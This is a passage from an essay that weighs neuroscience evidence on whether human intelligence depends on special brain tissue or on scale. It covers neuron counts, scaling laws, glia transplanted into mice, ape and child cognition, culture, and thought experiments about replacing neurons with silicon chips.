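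The departure is also an odd candidate for a special ingredient, since human neurons have fewer channels than expected. Some inhibitory neurons show a similar pattern. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons* reports that one type of human cell fires at a lower voltage than its mouse counterpart because it has fewer of certain potassium channels where the axon begins. This helps the cell respond quickly even though the membrane around its cell body is slow. In both cases, humans have different amounts of proteins that other mammals also use.

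### Neuron size and IQ

Few studies relate the properties of human neurons to the intelligence of the people they came from. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, collected IQ scores, brain scans and apparently healthy temporal lobe tissue from 46 surgical patients. They traced the complete dendrites of 72 neurons from 25 of the patients, and found that patients with longer dendrites tended to have higher IQ scores. The correlation was 0.51, so dendritic length accounted for about 26% of the variation in IQ.

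All neurons' spikes rise more slowly when the cell has just fired several others, but they slowed less in patients with an IQ above 100. During rapid firing, these patients' spikes still rose at 84% of their original speed, compared with 74% in the other patients. The researchers also simulated the 72 neurons and found that large dendrites help a cell time its spikes to rapid changes in its input. The largest cells could follow signals that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200.

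The sample is too small to show how strong the link is. With 25 patients, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The typical patient contributed two neurons out of the billions in the cortex. All the patients were also ill enough to need brain surgery, and most were taking epilepsy drugs, although the researchers found no relation between the cells' properties and the patients' medical histories. The correlation also doesn't show that long dendrites make people more intelligent. Whatever helps a brain develop well could independently lengthen dendrites and raise IQ.

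Even if the link is real and causal, it concerns differences in degree among people, who all have human tissue. It might help explain the gap between people and mice, which is wider on the same measure. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which human neurons timed their spikes to inputs that fluctuated up to 1,000 times a second, while mouse neurons showed little response above 100 to 200 times a second. Someone would have to test ape neurons to learn whether this helps explain the gap between people and apes.

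### Cell types and gene activity

People might have kinds of neuron that other animals lack. A team led by Ed Lein and Gábor Tamás described one candidate, the rosehip cell. It is an inhibitory neuron in the top layer of the human cortex that mainly contacts the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells in layer 3. The team found no cell in the mouse cortex that uses the same combination of genes, but other primates may have rosehip cells too.

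Gene activity is easier to compare between humans and other apes, because researchers can measure it in frozen tissue from animals that have died. In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, Jorstad and colleagues (2023) examined the same part of the temporal lobe in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Like Zaremba and colleagues with chickens, they sorted the cells into types by gene activity. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar cell types, in similar proportions and layers. These three species differed more from the two monkeys, in the proportions of certain deep-layer neurons that connect different parts of the cortex.

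Within those shared types, gene activity had changed faster in human neurons than in those of the other apes, but only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans. Glia varied more across species than neurons did. In a 2025 analysis of similar data, Starr and Fraser found that a very common type of excitatory neuron in layers 2 and 3 had changed unusually quickly in the human lineage. Most of the large, fast cells in the recordings above came from these layers.

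These comparisons come closest to directly testing whether human tissue has a special ingredient, and they are evidence against a new type of cell. They are less informative about how the cells behave, because a gene's activity shows roughly how much of a protein a cell is preparing to make, and a modest change in one channel protein could greatly alter a neuron's firing. Neither study linked the changes it found to any mental ability.

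### Genes that only humans have

Some human genes are absent from all other living species. Most of the well-studied ones arose when a mutation copied a stretch of DNA and the copy acquired a new function. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL act in the fetal brain, where they increase the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. NOTCH2NL keeps stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken copies of it.

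Heide and colleagues (2020) gave ARHGAP11B to marmosets, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. Xing and colleagues (2021) gave the gene to mice, which grew up with more cortical neurons and did better on tests of flexible memory. Both genes mainly provide more neurons of familiar kinds, so they support an explanation in terms of scale. (How far the number of neurons explains the human advantage is a separate matter.)

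SRGAP2C acts on the neurons themselves. It is an incomplete copy of an older gene, SRGAP2, whose protein helps dendritic spines mature and limits how many form. The copy's protein interferes with the original's. When Charrier and colleagues (2012) introduced SRGAP2C into mouse neurons, the spines took longer to mature and became more numerous, as in people. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that pyramidal cells in mice with the gene received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and that the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

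This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one gene and compared the results. It links a genetic change found only in humans to better learning. But the change works by adding synapses and slowing their development, which mouse neurons can do with the components they already have. If human intelligence required a fundamentally different kind of neuron, a single human gene would probably have little effect in a mouse neuron.

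### Human glia in mice

In the experiment that comes closest to swapping animal brain tissue for human tissue, Han and colleagues (2013) injected newborn mice with human glial progenitors, immature cells that can develop into astrocytes. Astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, help regulate the chemicals around synapses, and are larger and more complex in people than in mice. As the mice grew up, human cells replaced many of their own glia. The human astrocytes stayed large, formed connections with the mouse astrocytes and passed calcium signals along about three times as fast as the mouse cells did.

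In mice that received human glial progenitors, synapses strengthened more after repeated activity, and the animals learned faster. They did better at finding their way out of a maze, noticing that an object had moved, and remembering which sounds or places came with a shock. Mice that received mouse glial progenitors showed no improvement, so the injection alone can't explain the result.

This experiment mainly changed the substrate. The neurons were still mouse neurons, but the animals learned better with human cells around those neurons. This is the best evidence that something in human tissue, besides the number and wiring of neurons, affects mental performance, so a theory of intelligence based only on neurons may leave out something important.

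The mice with human glia learned ordinary mouse tasks more quickly, but they didn't acquire an ability that mice lack. The result also doesn't show that whatever helped them is unique to people. Nobody knows whether chimpanzee glia would have helped as much, and the effect may come from the size of human astrocytes, which would make the difference a matter of degree.

### Kind or degree?

Mahon asks whether each difference lies on a continuum or is a singularity. On present evidence, nearly all lie on a continuum. Human neurons are larger, have more synapses and contain familiar proteins in different amounts. The dendritic calcium spikes are the most plausible exception, since they may be a kind of event that other cortical neurons don't produce. Recordings from monkey neurons could begin to test this, and finding the spikes there would show that they aren't unique to humans.

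Fişek and Häusser point out that the brain has so many neurons and dendrites that even small quantitative changes in each could add up to a significant advantage. The evidence supports Jurvetson's remark that our brains' material is not very different from that of less intelligent animals, but his claim that we simply have more of it is too strong. Neuron shape, glia and synapse development have also changed, and at least two of these changes improve learning when researchers transfer them to mice.

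There is therefore little evidence that human intelligence depends on a material found only in human brains. These comparisons can't test whether it depends on living neurons, because every brain compared has them.

The experiments on mice don't test that belief either. They show that human glia and human genes can work in a mouse's brain, but a transistor has much less in common with a mouse neuron than a human cell does. If neurons are indispensable, the reason must be something they do in mice as well as in people, such as the chemistry that keeps a cell alive. Seth's argument concerns living tissue in general, so the similarity between human and animal brains doesn't count against it.

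## Does more cortex explain the human advantage?

According to Jurvetson, humans became more intelligent than other animals by adding cortex of the same kind. We can't test this by brain weight alone, because several animals have heavier brains than ours. A fin whale's brain weighs about 7 kilograms and an African elephant's more than 4, compared with about 1.5 for a person.

Biologists have often corrected for body size by dividing an animal's brain weight by the brain weight they would expect for an animal of that size. On this measure, the encephalization quotient, people score 7 or 8 and the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, even though gorillas seem to be more capable.

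The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that neuron count matters more than either measure. Brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, as crows and monkeys show.

### Counting nuclei in a suspension

Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent introduced their counting method, the isotropic fractionator, in 2005. Researchers cut a brain into blocks and grind each one in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Since nearly every brain cell has one nucleus, counting nuclei amounts to counting cells. They stain the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, shake the liquid until it is uniform and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. If a 100-nanolitre sample contains 100 nuclei, then 50 millilitres of the liquid contain 50 million.

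A second stain distinguishes neurons from other cells by binding to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. If the stain marks 30% of the nuclei, the block had 15 million neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect comparisons between species.

In stereology, the older method, researchers slice the tissue, count the cells in a random sample of very small volumes and scale up the count to estimate the total. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) compared stereology on the visual cortex of one side of a chimpanzee's brain with two versions of the suspension method on the other side, and found similar results.

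Even so, the usual human total of 86 billion neurons is less certain than it sounds. It comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that such a small sample is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five women's brains with the same method averaged 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

*The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons from three studies. In each study, the brain with the most had at least twice as many as the brain with the fewest.

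| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex | Method and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion in men, 67 billion in women | 16 billion is the usual figure; other averages run from 10 to 21 billion | Suspension for whole brains, both methods for cortex; nine whole brains |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion | Whole-brain figure calculated from brain weight; cortical figure based on very few animals |
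| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Suspension; very few animals |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Suspension; one animal |
| Pilot whale | No count | 37 billion, or about 3 billion | Stereology in ten animals gives the higher figure; a scaling rule predicts the lower |

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but that 97.5% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. The researchers suggest that these extra neurons process information from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. An elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but has about a third as many neurons.

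This result fits the claim that cortical neurons explain human abilities, but only because the claim changed. Herculano-Houzel previously proposed that the best guide to intelligence was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, which would put elephants far ahead of us. More recent work emphasizes the cortex alone, especially its association areas, which combine information from several senses. There may be good reasons for each change, but the elephant result is weaker evidence for a measure that researchers adjusted to fit it than for one they chose beforehand.

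### A scaled-up primate brain

In most mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger ones, so it gets heavy quickly. Primate neurons grow much less. Biologists describe the relationship with a power law,

M = a × N^b

where M is the weight of the cortex, N is its number of neurons, and a and b are constants for a group of animals. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give b as 1.087 for primates and 1.576 for other mammals. Ten times as many neurons would therefore make a primate's cortex about 12 times as heavy, and another mammal's about 38 times as heavy.

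Rodents show the contrast most clearly. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a 76-gram brain with about 1.6 billion neurons. Early counts put b at about 1.55 for whole rodent brains, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would have a brain weighing

76 g × (86 / 1.6)^1.55 ≈ 36,500 g

or about 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's own figure, in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), is 35 kilograms. No animal has a brain anywhere near that heavy.

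The calculation extends the rule to more than 50 times as many neurons as any rodent has, so small errors in b change the result a lot. If b were 1.45, the answer would be about 25 kilograms. The whole-brain figure also combines the cortex with the cerebellum, whose neurons are mostly tiny. For the cortex alone, the rule for non-primates implies that a cortex with 16 billion neurons would weigh nearly 20 kilograms, while the human cortex weighs about 1.2 kilograms.

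Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain enlarged. It is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of neurons in our cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain (excluding the cerebellum) is what we would expect of a primate, and is not the highest among primates.

The primate rule is only a rough guide. It predicts from brain weight that humans have 24.5 billion cortical neurons, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion in the standard count. It also overestimates the number for chimpanzees, though by less, and is nearly right for baboons. Larger primates may pack their neurons less tightly than the rule assumes, which wouldn't make humans unusual.

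Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report about 11,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortical surface in an elephant, 80,000 in a person and 123,000 in a squirrel monkey, so the cortex isn't made of identical units either. Jurvetson's phrase "more self-similar cortex" describes primates better than mammals in general, and it is an approximation even for primates.

### Do whales have more cortical neurons than people?

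Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology to study ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people are more intelligent, at least compared with whales and dolphins.

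Whales are closely related to cattle, pigs and other even-toed hoofed mammals, whose cortical neurons are large and sparse. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* therefore predicted in 2014 that whales would have far fewer cortical neurons than stereology suggested. Its scaling rule gives about 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale. For the average brain weight of Mortensen and colleagues' animals, it gives about 3.5 billion, less than a tenth of their estimate.

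Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the rule on a minke whale. They divided the right half of its cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in every block and doubled the total, which gave 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex. An earlier stereological study had found 12.8 billion in the same species.

They blame the earlier figure on sparse sampling. The stereologists had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, from about a dozen of more than 3,000 slices. In the pilot whales, Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million others.

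Sparse sampling doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. It should make some estimates too low and others too high, but the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. If the true number is about 3.5 billion, something must have inflated every estimate, perhaps counting in unusually dense parts of the cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues make a similar criticism of *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, a study of toothed whales that averaged the densities of several cortical layers without accounting for the thickness of the sparse top layer.

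The suspension method could also have undercounted the whale's neurons if the stain missed many of them. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that their count of other cells agrees well with the stereological one. But there were 133 billion of those cells, so 10 billion unstained neurons among them would hardly have affected the agreement. The stain did mark 54 billion neurons in the same animal's cerebellum, which is better evidence that it worked.

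The lower count is more likely to be right, since it includes the whole hemisphere and matches what we would expect from related animals, but it comes from one whale. The researchers preserved the left half of that whale's brain, and careful stereology on it, like that of Miller and colleagues on the chimpanzee, could settle much of the dispute.

If the higher count is right, pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people but show no known sign of human-level intelligence. Anyone who explains intelligence by neuron count would then have to argue that each whale neuron does less. Minke whale neurons have shorter dendrites and fewer spines than giraffe neurons, which is some evidence for this. But if neurons differ that much in what they can do, neuron count explains less about intelligence.

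### Does size predict ability?

Among non-human primates, the amount of cortex predicts cognitive ability fairly well. In *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability across Non-Human Primates*, Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) compared several brain measures with a ranking of 24 groups of primates by cognitive ability, which an earlier analysis had compiled from many experiments. Absolute brain size predicted the ranking best, and correcting for body size made the prediction worse. Measures of the neocortex, the layered part that makes up most of the human cortex, did no better than the size of the whole brain.

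Deaner and colleagues' result supports the idea that scale matters, but not that the cortex alone accounts for the effect. In primates the cortex and cerebellum grow together, so comparing primates can't easily separate their effects. The analysis also left out humans, so it can't show whether our abilities are what we'd expect of a primate with a brain our size.

Among people, brain size matters much less. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans and reasoning scores from more than 13,000 British volunteers and found a correlation of 0.19, so brain volume accounted for less than 4% of the variation in scores. Family background may explain some of this correlation, although other researchers have also found a weak correlation when comparing siblings.

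A weak correlation within a species is compatible with a strong effect between species. Human brains differ much less in size from one another than from macaque brains. Volume is also a poor guide to neuron number. Among the women's brains that Goriely discusses, a 1,014-gram brain had 72 billion neurons, while a 1,386-gram brain had 62 billion.

The range of cortical neuron counts among people is harder to reconcile with the idea that scale alone explains the human advantage. The average person has a little more than twice as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, but counts among people also vary by a factor of two or more, and the lowest, 7.2 billion, is close to the chimpanzee's. Measurement error probably accounts for part of this range. If most of it is real, however, some people have hardly more cortical neurons than a chimpanzee and still think like people, so the human advantage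 must depend partly on what those neurons do.

### Small-brained relatives

Extinct human species could provide a further test, since some had brains about the size of an ape's. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and had a brain of about 426 cubic centimetres. The primate rule predicts roughly 8 billion cortical neurons for *floresiensis*, about the same as for a chimpanzee.

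In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that *Homo naledi* buried its dead deep in the Rising Star cave system and scratched patterns on the walls. They inferred burial from bones that seemed to lie in shallow pits. Martinón-Torres and colleagues (2024) replied in *No scientific evidence that Homo naledi buried their dead and produced rock art* that the excavators hadn't shown that anyone dug the pits, and that nobody had dated the marks or shown that people made them. The claims remain too uncertain to be evidence against the view that more cortex explains the human advantage.

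The evidence from Flores is better. Excavators found stone tools in the same cave as the *floresiensis* bones, in layers from about 190,000 to 50,000 years old. Modern humans aren't known to have been on the island for most of that period, so *floresiensis* probably made the tools, although some critics argued that its brain was too small. Most specialists now accept the species, partly because similar but much older fossils have turned up elsewhere on the island, though some critics argued that the best-preserved skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder.

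The tools are mostly simple flakes, and researchers have taught captive apes to strike flakes from stone. But wild chimpanzees are not known to do anything comparable to making them regularly for over 100,000 years. This suggests that a brain with roughly as many neurons as an ape's could do more than ape brains do now, perhaps because it was organised differently. Casts of the inside of *naledi* skulls also show folds at the front that look more human than ape-like, though the shape of a brain's surface is weak evidence about its circuits.

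### Which parts grew?

Some parts of a bigger brain can be enlarged more than others. People have long credited human reasoning to an enlarged prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which is important for planning. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it made up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats these figures. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that the prefrontal region has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates.

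The two results differ partly because they define the prefrontal cortex differently. The researchers who counted neurons defined it as the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, which is easy to find in any species. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) objected in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* that much of the human prefrontal cortex lies behind this landmark. They used cell structure and function to draw the boundaries, and compared brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. By their measure, the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter is up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. The prefrontal share of the white matter beneath the cortex, which contains the long-distance fibres, is 1.7 times as large in humans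 as in chimpanzees.

The frontal lobes also include the areas that control movement, and the lobes' overall share of the cortex has changed less. Semendeferi, Lu and colleagues (2002) scanned living humans and apes for *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex* and found that the frontal lobes take up similar proportions of the cortex in all of them. In an earlier study, Semendeferi had found that area 10, at the front of the frontal lobes, takes up a larger share of the brain in humans than in apes. So some parts of the frontal lobes could have gained share at the expense of others while the overall share stayed the same.

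As primate brains get bigger, some regions consistently grow faster than others, so a region can take up more of a human brain than of a chimpanzee's and still be the size expected for a primate brain as large as ours. In *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, Robert Barton and Chris Venditti (2013) found that the human frontal lobes hadn't grown unusually compared with other regions. They suggested looking at networks spread across the brain, including the cerebellum.

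If they are right, an enlarged prefrontal cortex would largely be a result of scale, not a competing explanation. *A Brain for Speech* similarly reports that the prefrontal cortex grows along with association areas towards the back and sides of the brain, while the areas that handle movement and basic sensation change less. Donahue and colleagues' comparison covers only three species, so it can't show whether people depart from this trend.

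Either way, humans have more prefrontal neurons. Even if the share is 8% in both species, humans have about 1.3 billion and chimpanzees about 0.5 billion.

### Wiring and slow development

A brain can't keep growing without changing its wiring. If each neuron connected to a fixed percentage of the others, the number of connections would grow with the square of the number of neurons. Our cortex has roughly 2.3 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so it would have more than five times as many connections. As brains grew, the fibres would soon take up most of the space. In larger brains, each neuron therefore tends to connect to a smaller fraction of the others, and more of the processing happens within local groups.

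In *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, the neurobiologist Jon Kaas describes the need to reorganise wiring as a drawback of having a big brain. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway thinks reorganisation was at least as important in human evolution as the increase in size.

One change is in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links frontal areas involved in speech with the temporal lobe. Rilling, Glasser and colleagues (2008) traced it in *The evolution of the arcuate fasciculus revealed with comparative DTI*, using scans that measure the direction in which water diffuses along fibres. In people it reaches far into the part of the temporal lobe that handles word meanings, while in chimpanzees and macaques that extension was much smaller or absent. The scans can't show individual connections or which way signals travel, but this looks like a difference in architecture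 that a neuron count wouldn't measure.

Human brains also take longer to develop. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes our brain size mainly to growth that continues at a fetal rate into infancy, and describes this as a fairly simple change in gene regulation. A newborn's brain is only about 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution* (Miller, Duka and colleagues, 2012) examined myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along fibres. The number of insulated fibres reached its adult level at around sexual maturity in chimpanzees but was still increasing after adolescence in people.

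Slow development could help by giving a brain more time to grow, which is a matter of scale, and by leaving its circuits open to experience for longer. But it is an advantage only if there is something worth learning, and much of what children learn comes from other people.

### Children and apes on the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Other researchers later adapted these tests for ravens. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. The others were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture or working out what someone was trying to do.

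On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children were right about 74% of the time, and the apes 33 to 36%. If children simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, that we evolved particular skills for learning from others, and that these skills lead to our other advantages as we grow up.

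The result is also hard to explain by neuron numbers alone. People form nearly all their cortical neurons before birth, so the children already had more than twice as many as the chimpanzees, but they did not yet do measurably better on physical problems. The extra neurons may be necessary for what adults can do, but adult abilities also require years of development and learning.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019) dispute the comparison in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. The children had grown up in human families and the experimenters were also human, whereas many of the apes were orphans living in sanctuaries. Apes that people have raised from infancy often do better with human gestures. The chimpanzees also ranged from young animals to adults, while all the children were toddlers, so equal scores on the physical tests don't mean that the two species understand the physical world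 equally well.

### Language and accumulated knowledge

Language lets people pass on knowledge about things that aren't present, and it may also help them hold a thought in mind. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers. When participants could see the spools of thread an experimenter had laid out, they could lay out the same number of balloons. They made more mistakes when they had to remember how many spools there were. Frank and colleagues infer that number words help people keep track of exact quantities but aren't needed to understand that two sets match. Brain size doesn't explain the difference between Pirahã speakers and English speakers on this task.

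Language may matter more for acquiring such skills than for using them. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men who had lost most of their grammar through brain damage (*Agrammatic but numerate*). The men couldn't reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could still subtract, divide and work out sums with brackets.

In cumulative culture, each generation adds to what it learned from the last. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested for it in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), using a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and capuchin monkeys did no better. Five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-old children had at least two members who reached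 it, in much less time. The children copied and instructed one another and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

Chimpanzees can learn skills from others that they don't invent for themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 of them a machine that dispensed peanuts to any animal that fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. None of them solved it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to use the machine. So humans probably differ from apes in how reliably they pass skills on and improve them, not in having a capacity that apes completely lack.

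The fossil record supports a large role for culture. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* that our species already had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, although the rounded modern shape came later. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. A lack of neurons does not explain why nobody could do algebra 100,000 years ago.

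Culture and brain size probably also contributed to each other's growth. Skills such as cooking could have helped feed a larger brain, which could then learn more skills. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes human brain evolution as several such cycles that reinforced one another. If so, the question of whether the brain or the culture came first may not have a useful answer.

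### The current case for scale

The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that evolution increased the amount of information the human brain as a whole can process and share among systems such as memory, attention and learning. They accept that people have language, mathematics and elaborate social reasoning that other animals lack, but reject the idea that evolution added a special mechanism for each. The experiments that seem to reveal special mechanisms usually also demand more memory or attention, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

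Nested brackets show how more capacity can produce what looks like a new ability. To check that ([]) is correct, a reader must remember two open brackets and match them in reverse order. For ([{}]), the reader must remember three. A system with room for only two might treat the second string as meaningless, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the rule for nesting, even though the same system would succeed with a little more memory.

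Experiments on monkeys fit this account. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (2020), Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to touch bracket symbols on a screen in nested order, then tested them on new combinations. The monkeys often produced nested sequences, and with extra training they did about as well as young children. This suggests that monkeys can learn at least a simple form of a rule that some linguists consider uniquely human, though it doesn't show that they could use it in anything like a sentence.

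Cantlon and Piantadosi could explain Herrmann and colleagues' results by arguing that the social tasks required more information processing than the physical ones. Testing this would require social and physical problems that place the same demands on memory. If children were still far ahead only on the social ones, the capacity account would be hard to defend.

Some apes also have excellent memories. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu several numerals scattered across a screen for about a fifth of a second, then covered them with white squares. He could touch the squares in numerical order more accurately than university students. People who practised the task later matched him, so the test doesn't prove that chimpanzees have better memories. But "capacity" covers several abilities, which need not all have increased together.

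More neurons should make more capacity possible, but longer dendrites, denser connections or better communication between regions could also increase it. Evidence for Cantlon and Piantadosi's account is therefore only indirect evidence that humans simply have more cortex.

### More than scale or substrate

Nobody can say what percentage of the human advantage comes from scale, because our ancestors acquired more neurons, different brain proportions, new connections, a longer childhood, language and cumulative culture, and no living species has only some of these changes in their human form. Experiments that use human genes to give animals more neurons are a start, but those animals remain very far from human-level intelligence.

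Scale probably still explains much of the human advantage. Primates with bigger brains generally do better on tests, and the elephant and minke whale counts suggest that people have more cortical neurons than animals with much larger brains. An ape with a third as many neurons as a person might never learn calculus, however good its teachers. But the wide range among people, the toddlers' scores on physical tasks and the long delay between modern brains and writing show that having more neurons isn't enough.

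Jurvetson contrasts a better substrate with more of the same one, but leaves out two other possible explanations, architecture and culture. Architecture includes the new connections and the changed proportions. It is also part of why scaling works at all, since a brain that followed the rodent scaling rule would have to be impossibly heavy to have as many neurons as ours. Culture belongs to a population rather than to any one brain.

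Culture also makes it harder to say that human intelligence runs entirely on living tissue. People solve problems with written numerals, diagrams and libraries, which together contain more than any one brain could hold. Living people still have to read and apply this material, but some of what separates a modern mathematician from an ancestor with an equally large brain is already stored on paper.

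## Which properties of living neurons would another substrate have to reproduce?

Human neurons are much like those of other mammals, so if intelligence requires living neurons, the reason must be something that neurons in general do. Philosophers have looked for it by imagining replacing a neuron in a working brain with a silicon chip.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known version of this thought experiment is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). First, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to every input exactly as that neuron would have. Tiny transducers on the chip turn the electrical and chemical signals from other cells into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into signals those cells can use. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. This continues until chips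 have replaced every neuron, and the glia too if they matter to how the brain works.

Chalmers wanted to show that consciousness doesn't depend on the brain's material. Suppose that neurons can support consciousness and silicon can't, and that a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips. Then either his experience vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, or it gradually fades. If it fades, someone halfway through the replacement might watch a basketball game and see only a tepid pink, while telling everyone how bright the red uniforms are, because his behaviour hasn't changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe. Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that this argument begs the question. If consciousness does depend on its substrate, the person's experience would change as the chips went in.

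For intelligence, the thought experiment needs no such argument. If every chip does exactly what its neuron did, the person will finish the same crosswords as before. Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in a 1980 version, quoted in Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), that you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". But this conclusion depends on such chips being possible, which the thought experiment assumes. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells could have the organisation that a conscious mind needs.

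### What the chip would have to match

Cao thinks few other materials could perform the brain's functions. Evolution builds new functions from what already exists, so the processes that keep a neuron alive have become entangled with those that carry information. For example, cells produce adenosine when they break down ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, but neurons also have receptors for adenosine, and it makes people sleepy. To reproduce this signal, a chip replacing a neuron would have to track how much energy the neuron would have used.

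Cao also discusses nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, whereas most signalling molecules in the brain act on receptors at the cell surface. A neuron that releases it can affect nearby neurons without having a synapse with them. Seth concludes that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. He adds that dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas.

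Spikes may also serve the cell's metabolism. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that some neurons fire when they are otherwise inactive, because inactive cells accumulate harmful by-products of energy production and a spike uses up the surplus energy. Seth argues that a perfect replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism, which "just isn't the kind of thing silicon is suitable for".

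This example is weaker than it looks, because Chintaluri and Vogels supported their proposal mainly with computer models. In these models, a few variables represent the cell's energy and waste, and protective spikes occur without any actual waste to clear. A chip could do the same by keeping a running estimate of the waste its neuron would have produced and firing when the estimate got too high. The estimate might be hard to keep accurate, since a real cell's metabolism also depends on its blood supply and the surrounding glia. The chip might therefore have to track more variables, but it wouldn't have to metabolise anything.

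Engineers have imitated diffusing gases in much the same way. In 1998 Phil Husbands and colleagues at Sussex added a simulated gas, inspired by nitric oxide and represented as a set of numbers, to small artificial neural networks that controlled a robot. Some units released the gas, which spread out and changed how nearby units responded. Genetic algorithms evolved these networks to perform a visual task in fewer generations than ordinary networks needed. Real nitric oxide is much more complicated, but because diffusion smooths out differences between neighbouring points, a simulation may not need to track it at every point in the brain.

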